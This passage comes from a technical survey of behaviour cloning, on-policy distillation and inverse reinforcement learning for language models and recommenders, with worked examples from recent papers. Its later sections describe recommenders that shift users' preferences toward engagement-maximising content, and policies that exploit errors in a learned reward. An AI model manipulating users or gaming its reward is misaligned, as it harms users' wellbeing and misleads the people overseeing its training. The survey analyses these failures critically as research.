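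Better data can prevent the problem. Simchowitz and colleagues show that if the expert's states are spread smoothly in every direction, even plain cloning's error when deployed is at most about T times its total error on the demonstrations, multiplied by factors for the dimension and stability of the system. But good experts tend not to produce such data, because they visit a narrow range of states.

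Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues propose adding small random noise to the expert's actions in some of the demonstrations. In the two-system example, the noise would push x away from zero, and the recordings would show how the expert responds. This works even if the environment is unstable without control, provided the expert's control is stable. The noise doesn't have to reach every state, because it pushes the system in the same directions as a learner's mistakes would.

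On HalfCheetah, with enough injected noise, behaviour cloning performed about as well as methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On the Humanoid task, noise injection was more reliable than DAgger, whose early policies can reach states that are of little use for training. These results are good evidence that a designer can often collect recovery data in advance. However, they come from simulated robots, and few people would accept random steering in real traffic.

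### When no available model matches the expert

A language model chooses among discrete tokens, so it can match an expert's choices exactly if its policy class is rich enough. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study policy classes that are too limited to do this. They take the squared Hellinger distance between the distributions of the learned policy's rollouts and the expert's, and divide it by the same distance for the best policy in the class. For next-token prediction with the logarithmic loss, this ratio can grow in proportion to the sequence length T, even with unlimited data.

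To see how, suppose a model has to copy 100-token replies and training can choose only between two policies. Policy A copies the expert perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1% it gives each of the expert's tokens a probability of 0.1. Policy B gets the first token right half the time on every prompt and makes no other mistakes. The average logarithmic loss per reply is

$$\text{A: } 0.01\times 100\times\ln 10 = 2.30,\qquad \text{B: } \ln 2 = 0.69$$

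Training therefore selects B, which is right half the time, over A, which is right 99% of the time. The squared Hellinger distance is about 0.59 for B and 0.02 for A, a ratio of 29. With replies of 30 tokens or fewer, A would have had the lower loss. Length matters because the loss on a reply the policy can't produce grows with each token, while the damage from getting that reply wrong doesn't depend on its length.

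The recordings contain enough information to avoid this. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which compares policies in pairs on whole demonstrations and limits how much any one demonstration counts. In the example, the 1% of bad replies could no longer outweigh the rest, so the method would choose A. Its ratio stays below a constant however long the replies are. But it must search over pairs of policies using products of T probability ratios, which is impractical for large models.

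Rohatgi and colleagues then ask whether a method that needs less computation could do as well. They prove that for any method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step, including some interactive methods, there is a problem on which the ratio grows at least in proportion to T. In their construction, each step has its own policy and the best available policy is wrong by only about $2^{-T}$, so we can infer little from the result about how large the damage is in practice. The ratio can even become infinite if a policy gives zero probability to something the expert does, but when the student can see the expert's probabilities, mixing them into the loss prevents this.

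The difficulty remains even without per-token losses. For a simple class of models with fixed features, no fast algorithm can keep the ratio constant, or even close to constant, unless a problem that cryptographers believe to be hard is easy. When the vocabulary has only two tokens, however, an algorithm that learns blocks of K tokens at a time reduces the ratio to about T/K. The computing time and the number of demonstrations both rise steeply with K, so in practice K would have to be small.

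### On-policy distillation

Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher model. In its offline form, the teacher writes replies and the student learns to predict them, which is behaviour cloning. Language-model researchers call this supervised fine-tuning. On-policy distillation is the online form:

1. The student receives a prompt and writes a reply.
2. The teacher reads the reply and calculates, for each token, the probability that it would have chosen that token at that point. It doesn't write anything itself.
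3. Each token gets a score, the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An update makes tokens with high scores more likely and tokens with low scores less likely.
5. The updated student writes new replies, and the process repeats.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is ln 0.1, or about −2.3. If the teacher gives it 0.8, the score is about 0.47. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes these scores as a reward for every token, which makes the method a form of reinforcement learning in which the teacher supplies the reward. The method also resembles DAgger, but the teacher rates the student's action instead of naming the right one, and each update uses fresh replies.

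With student π̂ and teacher π\*, supervised fine-tuning and on-policy distillation minimise two different averages:

$$\text{offline: } \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}\right],\qquad \text{on-policy: } \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{\hat\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}\right]$$

The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence penalises a student for giving low probability to replies the teacher would write. The reverse KL divergence instead penalises it for writing replies the teacher wouldn't, so a small student can leave out the teacher's replies that it can't reproduce.

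### A handicap that doesn't depend on length

*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats a complete reply as one action, so the horizon T is 1 and errors can't compound. Offline learning can still fail badly if the student can't represent the expert.

In their hard case, each prompt has three possible replies. The expert nearly always gives a correct reply that the student can't produce, perhaps because it skips steps that a small model has to write out. Of the two replies that the student can produce, one is correct, and the expert gives it once in K times. With K = 1,000, there is a 37% chance that a thousand demonstrations for a prompt never include it, and the student then has to guess. In general, the best student policy can beat any offline learner by an amount on the order of

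$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{K\ln|\Pi|}{n}\right)$$

where K is the largest ratio between the probability that the best student policy gives to a reply and the probability that the expert gives to it. If the student can represent the expert, K is 1.

An online student can write one of the two replies and ask the teacher for its probability. The answer is 0.001 if the reply is correct and 0 if it's wrong, so the student needs only one question to find out which reply is correct.

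This works because the teacher's probabilities happen to reflect which replies are correct. Zhang, Gai and colleagues show that online imitation succeeds if the teacher's other preferences, such as for short answers, don't favour bad policies among those the student can represent. In their example, each action has two coordinates and earns a reward if the second is positive. The expert's actions scatter around (−2, 2). A student whose first coordinate must average 0 can still match the expert's second coordinate, and it earns the reward 97.7% of the time. A student whose two coordinates must have the same average settles at (0, 0) and earns the reward half the time. Neither student can represent the expert's policy, but only the second has to give up reward to get closer to it.

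Two models can therefore perform similarly even when the distributions of their replies are far apart. Zhang, Gai and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528, a very large reasoning model, with an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it. On competition mathematics, the distributions of reply lengths alone differed by about 30 percentage points in total variation, while accuracy differed by only 5.5 points. Guarantees based on matching whole replies, like those of Rohatgi and colleagues, may thus understate the reward a model will earn.

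Their experiments first test the case where the student can represent the expert. They trained a model by reinforcement learning, then used it as the expert for a fresh copy of the original model. On an arithmetic puzzle and two sets of mathematics problems, supervised fine-tuning matched the expert, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Fine-tuning fell well short when the demonstrations came from outside the student's model family. For grade-school mathematics, they came from a much larger DeepSeek model with over 95% accuracy. Fine-tuning on that model's replies also lowered the student's score on a general knowledge test by more than 2 points, compared with at most 0.5 for the representable expert.

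These results are strong evidence that fine-tuning is enough for a representable expert, but weaker evidence that online learning fixes the problem for unrepresentable ones, because the main comparison doesn't include on-policy distillation from the same experts. A separate experiment did distil two larger teachers into a 1.5-billion-parameter student. One teacher raised the student's accuracy from 25.0% to 32.8% and the other only to 27.1%, so interaction alone doesn't guarantee a large gain.

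### An expert that slips

In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues assume that the learner's policy class contains a good expert but that the learner sees demonstrations only from a noisy version of it. At every step, the noisy expert follows the good one with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from some noise distribution. The learner has to do as well as the good expert, so copying the demonstrations, including their noisy actions, isn't enough.

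For offline learning, the number of demonstrations needed in the worst case grows like $(1-\eta)^{-T}$, even if the learner knows η and the noise distribution. With η = 0.05 and T = 100,

$$0.95^{-100} \approx 169$$

The exact exponent in the bound is −T − 2, which gives 187. With T = 1,000 the factor is about $10^{22}$.

The number 169 means that only one demonstration in 169 contains no slip. If a slip leads permanently away from the good expert's path, the other demonstrations don't show how that path ends. Even if the learner knows exactly how often slips occur, it can't reconstruct states that hardly ever appear in the data.

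In the online setting, the learner runs its own policy and asks the noisy expert what it would do in each state. The learner doesn't carry out the expert's answer, so a wrong answer doesn't affect the next state. The noise only makes individual labels unreliable, and collecting more labels averages it out. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, needs a number of rounds that grows like $T^2/(1-\eta)^2$ when the learner knows the noise.

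For η = 0.05 and T = 100, that comes to about 11,000, which is larger than 187. The general online guarantee has the better dependence on T only from about 210 steps onwards. But a second result is much better when the good expert is deterministic and the noise is spread over many actions. The required number of rounds then doesn't depend on T, and 5% noise multiplies it by only about 1.1. The learner also doesn't need to know the noise, as long as the right action remains more likely than any particular wrong action.

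The first experiment used a small transformer that adds 31 numbers modulo 7 and writes out its intermediate results. With a clean teacher, supervised fine-tuning learned fastest. The researchers then made the teacher err with probability 0.2 at each token and produce only random tokens once the text contained an error. With this teacher, a practical version of NAIL reached perfect accuracy, while fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the teacher.

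Ordinary on-policy distillation and NAIL both train on the student's own text. The main difference is that NAIL's student always writes its most probable token, while the ordinary student samples at random. In this test, a sampled mistake made the teacher's feedback useless for the rest of the reply, which strongly favoured NAIL. The result therefore supports careful use of online feedback more than it supports ordinary on-policy distillation.

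The second experiment used grade-school mathematics, with a 1-billion-parameter teacher and a 270-million-parameter student. The "noisy" teacher was the same 1-billion-parameter model, sampled so randomly that its accuracy fell from 59.9% to 0%, and only the reverse-KL version of NAIL learned anything from it. With the clean teacher, all the online methods clearly beat fine-tuning.

### Why distillation helps

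The findings of the two June 2026 papers are compatible because the papers set different targets for the student. Zhang, Gai and colleagues find that on-policy distillation adds nothing when the student can represent the expert, but their target is the expert that produced the data. Sriraman and colleagues find that online learning does better in that case, where the target is a better policy that the data show only imperfectly. Without noise, the two targets are the same and the findings agree. Consistent with this, fine-tuning did best in the addition task when the teacher was clean.

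In the second paper's mathematics test, the online methods led even without noise, which supports the first paper's explanation. The student was about a quarter of the teacher's size and probably couldn't represent the teacher's policy, which could account for the lead.

The papers conflict over one common practice, in which the teacher has the same architecture as the student but has gone through reinforcement learning. Sriraman and colleagues cite earlier work as showing that on-policy distillation beats fine-tuning with such teachers, and suggest the teacher's noise as the reason. Zhang, Gai and colleagues tested this kind of teacher on three tasks and found no advantage for on-policy distillation. Their result is probably the better guide when teacher and student start from the same base model and the teacher's replies are good. Online feedback might still be worthwhile when the teacher's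 replies are worse. Neither group varied the student's size and the teacher's noise separately on one task, so we can't tell how much each contributes in practice.

Later work suggests that neither explanation is complete. The noisy-expert model assumes that the teacher's feedback is as good on the student's text as on its own. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (2026) tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, counting a signal as noisy if the teacher favoured a wrong answer or disfavoured a correct one. The share of noisy signals rose with teacher size, from 30.6% at 4 billion parameters to 34.7% at 30 billion and 50.6% at 235 billion, which is about chance level. The suggested reason is that the student's text is less familiar to larger teachers, which is a distribution shift on the teacher's side.

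It isn't clear how much this noise matters. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) cites a finding by Ding and Zhang, apparently from the same study, that removing the noisy signals can leave the student's performance largely unchanged. The student may also learn from something other than the teacher's correct answers. In *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026), distillation from a teacher with additional reinforcement learning worked even on problems the teacher always got wrong, while a teacher trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems it always solved.

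In other experiments too, a teacher's quality was a poor predictor of how well it taught. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) found that the most capable of several teachers was the least effective, because its scores on the student's replies pushed the student in the wrong direction. The most effective teacher was the same size as the student and had been trained with reinforcement learning. This fits the condition Zhang, Gai and colleagues derived, that the teacher's preferences must agree with reward among the replies the student can write.

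Di, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation*, explain part of this fragility by studying students that learn from several teachers. They also treat the student's starting model as a teacher, since training often keeps the student close to it. The forward divergence leads to an ordinary average of the teachers' probabilities, and the reverse divergence to a geometric average, rescaled to add up to 1. For a question with two possible answers and two equally weighted teachers, this gives:

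| Probability of the correct answer | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| One teacher says 0.99, the other 0.5 | 0.745 | 0.909 |
| One teacher says 0.99, the other 0.000001 | 0.495 | 0.010 |

The reverse divergence preserves a confident teacher's knowledge better when the other teacher is unsure. But if one teacher gives the correct answer almost no probability, the student can end up doing the same.

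A compromise between supervised fine-tuning and ordinary on-policy distillation may work better than either. In *Step-Level On-Policy Distillation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the student writes a complete reply, and the teacher then writes its own version of individual steps, given what the student had written up to that point. The student therefore gets corrections longer than a single token, in situations it actually reaches. This did substantially better than both methods on reasoning and agent tasks.

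## Inverse reinforcement learning in recommenders and language models

On-policy distillation requires a teacher model that can score the student's output. Recommenders have no such teacher, and for many language tasks the designer has only a collection of good answers. In both cases, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can supply a reward instead. IRL is more complicated for recommenders because the logs record users' behaviour, but the policy that needs training is the recommender's.

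### Users as demonstrators

One way around this is to imitate a good recommender. *Beyond Static LLM Policies* (2025) does this with the same adversarial training as GAIL, in which the recommender earns reward when a discriminator classifies its choices as an expert's. This assumes that an expert recommender exists. The alternative is to treat the users as the experts and infer what they want.

Ziming Li (2020), in *Optimizing Interactive Systems with Data-driven Objectives*, an early thesis on this idea, models the user as the agent and the system as the environment. The state is what the system shows, the action is the user's response, and the transition rule is how the system reacts. Unlike a road, this environment has a designer who can change the transition rule. The method repeats three steps:

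1. Collect users' rollouts and infer a reward from them by IRL.
2. Swap the roles, so that the system is the agent and its action is the next thing it shows. Use reinforcement learning to find the responses that bring users the most inferred reward.
3. Let users adapt to the new system, and collect new rollouts.

Li tested this on simulated systems with 64 states, a quarter of which were worth 1 point to the user. After each user action, the system could choose among 2, 8 or 32 next states. The table gives the average value to users over 40 systems. In the "contrary" column, 60% of the rollouts came from users who always picked the action that an optimal user would be least likely to take.

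| Possible next states | Before | After, optimal users | After, 60% contrary | After, with true scores for each rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.92 | 3.86 | 3.71 | 4.08 |
| 8 | 1.98 | 4.04 | 3.41 | 4.21 |
| 32 | 1.50 | 2.45 | 1.92 | 4.21 |

The method helped in every case, even when most users acted against their own interests, so part of the gain may not depend on an accurate reward. With 32 options, the method achieved far less than it did with true scores. Li found that as the system improved, users' paths became more alike, which left less evidence about what users wanted and made the reward harder to infer.

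Li also applied IRL to a chatbot, using about 157,000 exchanges from film scripts as demonstrations and learning a reward for each word. Human judges preferred its replies to an ordinary supervised model's in 44% of comparisons and preferred the supervised model's in 27%. But a version trained by adversarial imitation, without the word-level reward, did almost as well, averaging 0.53 on a quality scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.54 for the learned reward and 0.40 for supervised learning. Judges rated 59% of the replies from both adversarial versions as unusable, and they often disagreed with each other. For dialogue systems that help with tasks such as bookings, Li later found that simple supervised methods performed about as well as the best reinforcement learning methods, and one of them received the highest user ratings.

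### Recent recommenders

*MTRec* (2025) also treats users as agents. The state is the user's history plus the item on display, and the action is a positive or negative response, such as clicking or skipping. *MTRec* infers the user's satisfaction with a form of offline IQ-Learn that estimates a distribution of possible rewards instead of a single value, since the same video may please someone one day and annoy them another. It uses the inferred reward as an extra training signal for an existing recommender.

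In a seven-day test on a commercial short-video platform, average viewing time rose by 7%. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because real users responded to the change. But viewing time measures engagement, and *MTRec* starts from the observation that engagement can be a poor guide to satisfaction. The test therefore doesn't show whether users were more satisfied.

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphRAG-IRL*, treat the items that a user rated highly or clicked on, in order, as a demonstration. At each step, their model gives a reward R(s, a) to every candidate item and minimises

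$$-\ln\frac{e^{R(s,a^*)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{R(s,a')}}$$

where a\* is the item the user chose. If the chosen film has a reward of 2 and two other candidates have 1 and 0, the model gives the user's choice a probability of 0.67. The inputs to the reward include the user's past tastes and the reactions of similar users, which a graph of items, categories and tags helps to supply.

The method beat supervised baselines on NDCG@10 by 15.7% on MovieLens and 16.6% on KuaiRand, a dataset of short videos. NDCG@10 measures how close the right item appears to the top of a ten-item list. It is unclear how much of the gain is due to IRL. Liang and colleagues point out that their loss is single-step maximum entropy IRL. With no later steps to consider, it is also behaviour cloning of the user's choices. The graph explains part of the gain, and comparing the candidates with each other may explain another part,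 since the baselines scored each item separately. The competing candidates were random items that the user may never have seen, so the user didn't necessarily prefer the chosen item to them.

*Inverse Theory of Mind Modeling for Content Recommendation* (2026) raises the further concern that rewards like *MTRec*'s are numbers and don't explain why a user acts. A designer can't easily tell whether a high reward reflects enjoyment or habit.

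### What people do and what they want

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan argue that the main problem is the assumption that behaviour reveals preferences. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side with different preferences. A platform that tries to maximise users' wellbeing can still harm them if it observes only engagement.

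In a simplified version, the forward-looking side decides whether to open an app, and impulse alone decides whether to watch another clip. Each clip takes time that would otherwise be worth 1 point.

| | Value of each clip | Chance of watching another | Average clips per session | Net benefit per session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary clips | 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| Prank clips | 1.1 | 90% | 10 | 1 |
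| Slightly worse prank clips | 0.9 | 90% | 10 | −1 |

The user watches five times as many prank clips for half the benefit. An IRL method that assumes the user has a single, consistent set of preferences would infer that the user prefers pranks. If the platform then lets the pranks get slightly worse, the user's forward-looking side stops opening the app. In Kleinberg and colleagues' full model, users can also quit suddenly after a long rise in engagement. Whether more engagement is good for users depends on how the content changes. More valuable clips would raise both engagement and benefit.

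One reply is to use a better model of the user. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models people who don't yet know what they like, such as a film viewer who is still trying out genres. The predictor has data on the viewer's choices but not on how much they enjoyed each film, and it updates its estimate as the viewer learns. This model explains why an early choice may be a poor guide to taste, but it doesn't cover people who know they'll regret another hour of prank videos and watch anyway. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a person's wants from their mistakes, so the designer has to add an assumption or another source of data, such as users' answers when asked the next day.

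Another response is to observe the same people under different conditions, since varied environments help an inferred reward transfer, as *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also notes. A platform could create this variety by randomly switching users between recommenders. But this assumes the user's reward stays the same, and a recommender may change it.

Suppose a user clicks on 60% of calm videos and 50% of angry ones, but after watching ten angry videos starts clicking on 90% of them. Over 100 videos, a recommender that shows only calm ones gets 60 clicks on average, while one that shows only angry ones gets 86 (5 from the first ten and 81 from the rest). Reinforcement learning with a long horizon would therefore favour the angry videos. IRL on the later logs would infer that the user likes angry videos, which would be true by then, but only because the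 recommender had changed the user's taste.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2022) train a model on past interactions to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that has not yet been deployed. The designer then defines a set of "safe" shifts, for example those that would happen without the system's influence, and penalises the recommender for causing others. In simulations, this avoided manipulative behaviour while still producing engagement.

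The approach makes the designer's value judgement explicit, which seems better than leaving it hidden in a click-based reward. It still needs accurate predictions of how people change, but logs from an existing recommender only include users it has influenced. Ruling out every unusual shift would also rule out some good ones, such as a lasting interest in chess that began with a recommended video.

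### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

Someone who writes example answers for a chatbot is a more deliberate demonstrator than someone scrolling through videos. Language models usually learn from such answers through supervised fine-tuning, which is behaviour cloning. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that supervised fine-tuning is also a special case of IQ-Learn, which replaces the separate reward and policy with a single Q-function.

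Take each token as an action, so that the next state is certain, and set the discount factor to 1. Without its penalty on large rewards, IQ-Learn looks for the Q that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\right)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[V(s_1)\right]$$

Each term in the sum is the reward that Q implies for one token, so the sum is the expert's total reward. V(s₁) is the highest total reward any policy could get from the prompt, including the entropy bonus. The objective measures how close the expert's total comes to that maximum.

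In IQ-Learn, ln π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Adding and subtracting V(s_t) at every step therefore gives

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_{t+1})\right)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_1)-V(s_{T+1})$$

Nothing follows the last token, so V(s_{T+1}) is zero, and V(s₁) cancels with the last term of the objective. The objective therefore reduces to the average of Σ ln π(a_t | s_t) over the demonstrations, which is what supervised fine-tuning maximises.

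The implied reward for a token is

$$r(s_t,a_t)=\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)+V(s_t)-V(s_{t+1})$$

The two V terms are potential-based shaping, so we can drop them and use ln π as the reward. But the usual ambiguity remains, so we can't tell from fine-tuning which reward the expert had. With the entropy bonus, the best policy for the reward ln π is π itself, so this reward alone adds no information beyond what the fine-tuned model already contains.

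To improve on the fine-tuned model, Li and colleagues compare it with a copy saved halfway through training:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\ln\pi_{\text{final}}(a\mid s)-\ln\pi_{\text{half}}(a\mid s)$$

A token whose probability rose from 0.3 to 0.6 gets a reward of ln 2, or 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 0.2 to 0.1 gets −0.69. Subtracting the old log probability also removes a bias towards short replies, which arises because log probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total. When a correct overtime calculation was changed to multiply by 2.2 instead of 1.2, the wrong digit got a low reward.

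They fine-tuned four models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further on the same prompts with this reward. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models to the fine-tuned ones in 55% to 67% of comparisons, depending on the model and benchmark. Without the halfway copy, the rate was 40% to 51%, so the improvement depended on comparing the two copies. The reward probably works by pushing the model further in the direction fine-tuning was already moving it.

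Li and colleagues also prove that errors in the reward are at most proportional to errors in the policy. The proof requires a strongly convex penalty on rewards, but the equivalence with fine-tuning holds only without one, so the proof doesn't cover the reward they extract.

### Learning what good reasoning looks like

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, train a separate network to judge reasoning. Their method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial IRL to written solutions. If the network simply had to tell the expert's solutions from the model's, it could do so by their style. R-AIRL therefore sorts solutions as follows:

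- Good solutions are the expert's, plus any of the model's own that reach the same final answer as the expert.
- Bad solutions are the model's other attempts, plus copies of the expert's solutions with errors inserted.

The network, called the critic, estimates the probability D that a token belongs to a good solution, and the reward is ln D − ln(1 − D). The critic can score every token (dense), every fifteenth token (interval) or only the last token (sparse). The model writes several solutions to each problem, and training favours those with an above-average reward. Training alternates between updating the critic and updating the model.

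The tests covered grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), questions from many academic fields (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). The table gives the percentage of held-out questions answered correctly with one attempt, using whichever version of R-AIRL did best:

| Model | Method | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro | MedReason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fine-tuning | 70.1 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| | R-AIRL | 85.8 | 50.6 | 67.1 |
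| Llama3.1-8B | Fine-tuning | 66.6 | 47.2 | 79.5 |
| | R-AIRL | 80.6 | 43.3 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | Fine-tuning | 76.6 | 53.9 | 67.4 |
| | R-AIRL | 90.4 | 55.6 | 69.2 |

R-AIRL scored higher in seven of the nine cases and lower with Llama on MMLU-Pro and MedReason. The gains on GSM8K are large, but the other four are about two points each, with overlapping confidence intervals. The comparison also favours R-AIRL because it uses the best of three versions, which was the sparse one in seven cases.

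If the expert's answers are right, comparing the model's answers with them is much like using an answer key, though Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external checker. Fine-tuning uses no information about whether the model's own attempts are correct. The results are therefore good evidence that training a model on its own attempts with a learned reward can beat fine-tuning it on the same demonstrations, but they don't show how much of the gain comes from inferring the quality of the reasoning.

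After training, the critic can also help choose among a model's solutions. Picking the solution with the highest average reward out of 16 was more accurate than picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. Critics trained on one task or model also helped to choose among solutions from another. With many samples, taking the most common answer worked better than relying on the critic alone, and weighting the votes by reward worked best.

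Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the critic can locate errors by changing one number or operator in a correct solution and looking for the sharpest drop in reward. With the dense version, the drop came within one token of the error in 48% to 66% of cases, compared with about 12% by chance. Their highest figure, 86.1%, includes drops up to seven tokens from the error, for which chance would give about 56%. The critic had trained on solutions with inserted errors, so it may do worse on mistakes that arise naturally.

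### Why a detour through a reward can help

A reward learned from a dataset can't contain more information about the task than the dataset does. Generating more text with a language model and scoring it with that reward doesn't add any information about the task either. Part IV of Swamy's thesis is about why learning a reward first still tends to give better results than training the policy directly.

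The data there are preferences, not demonstrations. Each example is a pair of replies to the same prompt with a label for which is better. The standard model gives the probability that reply ξ beats reply ξ′ as

$$P(\xi \succ \xi')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(\xi)-r(\xi'))}}$$

The two-stage method fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy on its own replies, scored by that model. The direct method, DPO, fits the policy to the labels in one step, using the policy's own log-probability for a reply, relative to the starting model, as the reward. Swamy proves that both methods give the same policy under certain assumptions, including that rewards and policies come from equally rich classes and that training is exact. The equivalence between fine-tuning and IQ-Learn is a similar result for demonstrations.

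In practice they differed. Swamy trained models to summarise posts, using the same starting model, preference data and loss for both methods. In the two-stage version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new training pair. GPT-4o consistently rated the two-stage version higher. Swamy then tested several explanations:

| Possible explanation | Evidence |
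|---|---|
| The policy's own replies add information | Their labels came from a reward model trained on the same preferences |
| The two-stage method stays closer to the starting model | The gap appeared with the same penalty for both |
| Extra replies make optimisation easier | Nearly three times as many prompts barely helped |
| Reward models make better use of varied data | The gap remained when all the training replies came from one model |
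| Reward models generalise better | They did, even on familiar kinds of replies, but this still needs explaining |

Swamy favours a sixth explanation, that judging an answer is often simpler than producing one. In a maze of 10,000 squares, a reward only has to identify the goal, while a policy has to give the right direction in every square. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so the two-stage method can learn a simple reward from limited data and then use computation to work out the complicated policy, which the direct method has to learn from the data. The two-stage method adds no new information, but it considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward, which rules out many others that would fit the data equally well.

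In support of this explanation, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. The explanation also predicts that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as producing, and Swamy tested this in two ways. The first test used two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the two-stage method's win rate was only about one percentage point higher. The other test replaced the judge with ROUGE-L, an automatic score that counts the words a summary shares, in the same order, with a hidden human-written summary. A model would need the hidden summary to judge by this score, and if it had that summary, it could copy it. The second stage did not improve the score, although further direct training improved it slightly.

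These results fit the explanation well but don't exclude others. A reward model that can't see the reference summary may be inaccurate, in which case any explanation would predict little gain. Policies also can't differ as much when summaries are only two words long. Swamy acknowledges that the other factors are hard to rule out and may still contribute.

The argument about simplicity also applies to demonstrations, and Ng and Russell made a version of it for IRL in 2000. Simplicity helps only if the learner favours simple rewards. A reward extracted from the policy's own probabilities, as in *Beyond Imitation*, is as complicated as the policy, whereas R-AIRL's separate critic could in principle learn something simpler. The size of the advantage doesn't transfer to demonstrations, because preferences include worse replies while demonstrations show only good ones, so an IRL method has to generate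 the bad examples itself. Swamy cites similar advantages for learned rewards in work on demonstrations and reasoning, but ran the two-word and ROUGE-L tests only on preferences.

### When the policy exploits errors in the reward

A learned reward is most accurate on outputs like those it was trained on, and optimisation moves the policy away from them. Suppose a model can write many equally good replies, and the reward's errors in scoring them are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest score among 16 replies overstates the reply's quality by about 1.8 on average, and the highest among 1,000 by about 3.2. Choosing from more replies therefore raises the score without improving quality, and a policy trained on these scores learns to produce the replies that the reward overrates.

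Updating the reward model on the policy's new outputs helps. In simulated control tasks, Swamy found that freezing the reward model partway through training consistently lowered performance. Preference methods need fresh labels to update the reward model. IRL can update it without them because it treats the demonstrations as good and the learner's current outputs as worse. That assumption becomes misleading once the learner's outputs are also good. R-AIRL reduces this problem by counting solutions that reach the expert's answer as good.

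Even so, the dense version of R-AIRL failed badly in one case. Qwen2.5-7B answered 38.4% of GSM8K questions correctly after training on dense rewards, compared with 70.1% after fine-tuning and 85.8% with sparse rewards. Using the critic to pick the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 38.4% to 55.7%, but the critic was a poor target for training. Fanconi and colleagues attribute the instability of dense rewards to the critic's mistakes on individual tokens, which add noise to the training signal. On MMLU-Pro, they also saw the learned reward rise without a lasting gain in accuracy. They could detect this because they had held-out questions with known answers. For open-ended tasks, a designer would need human judgments or some other independent check.
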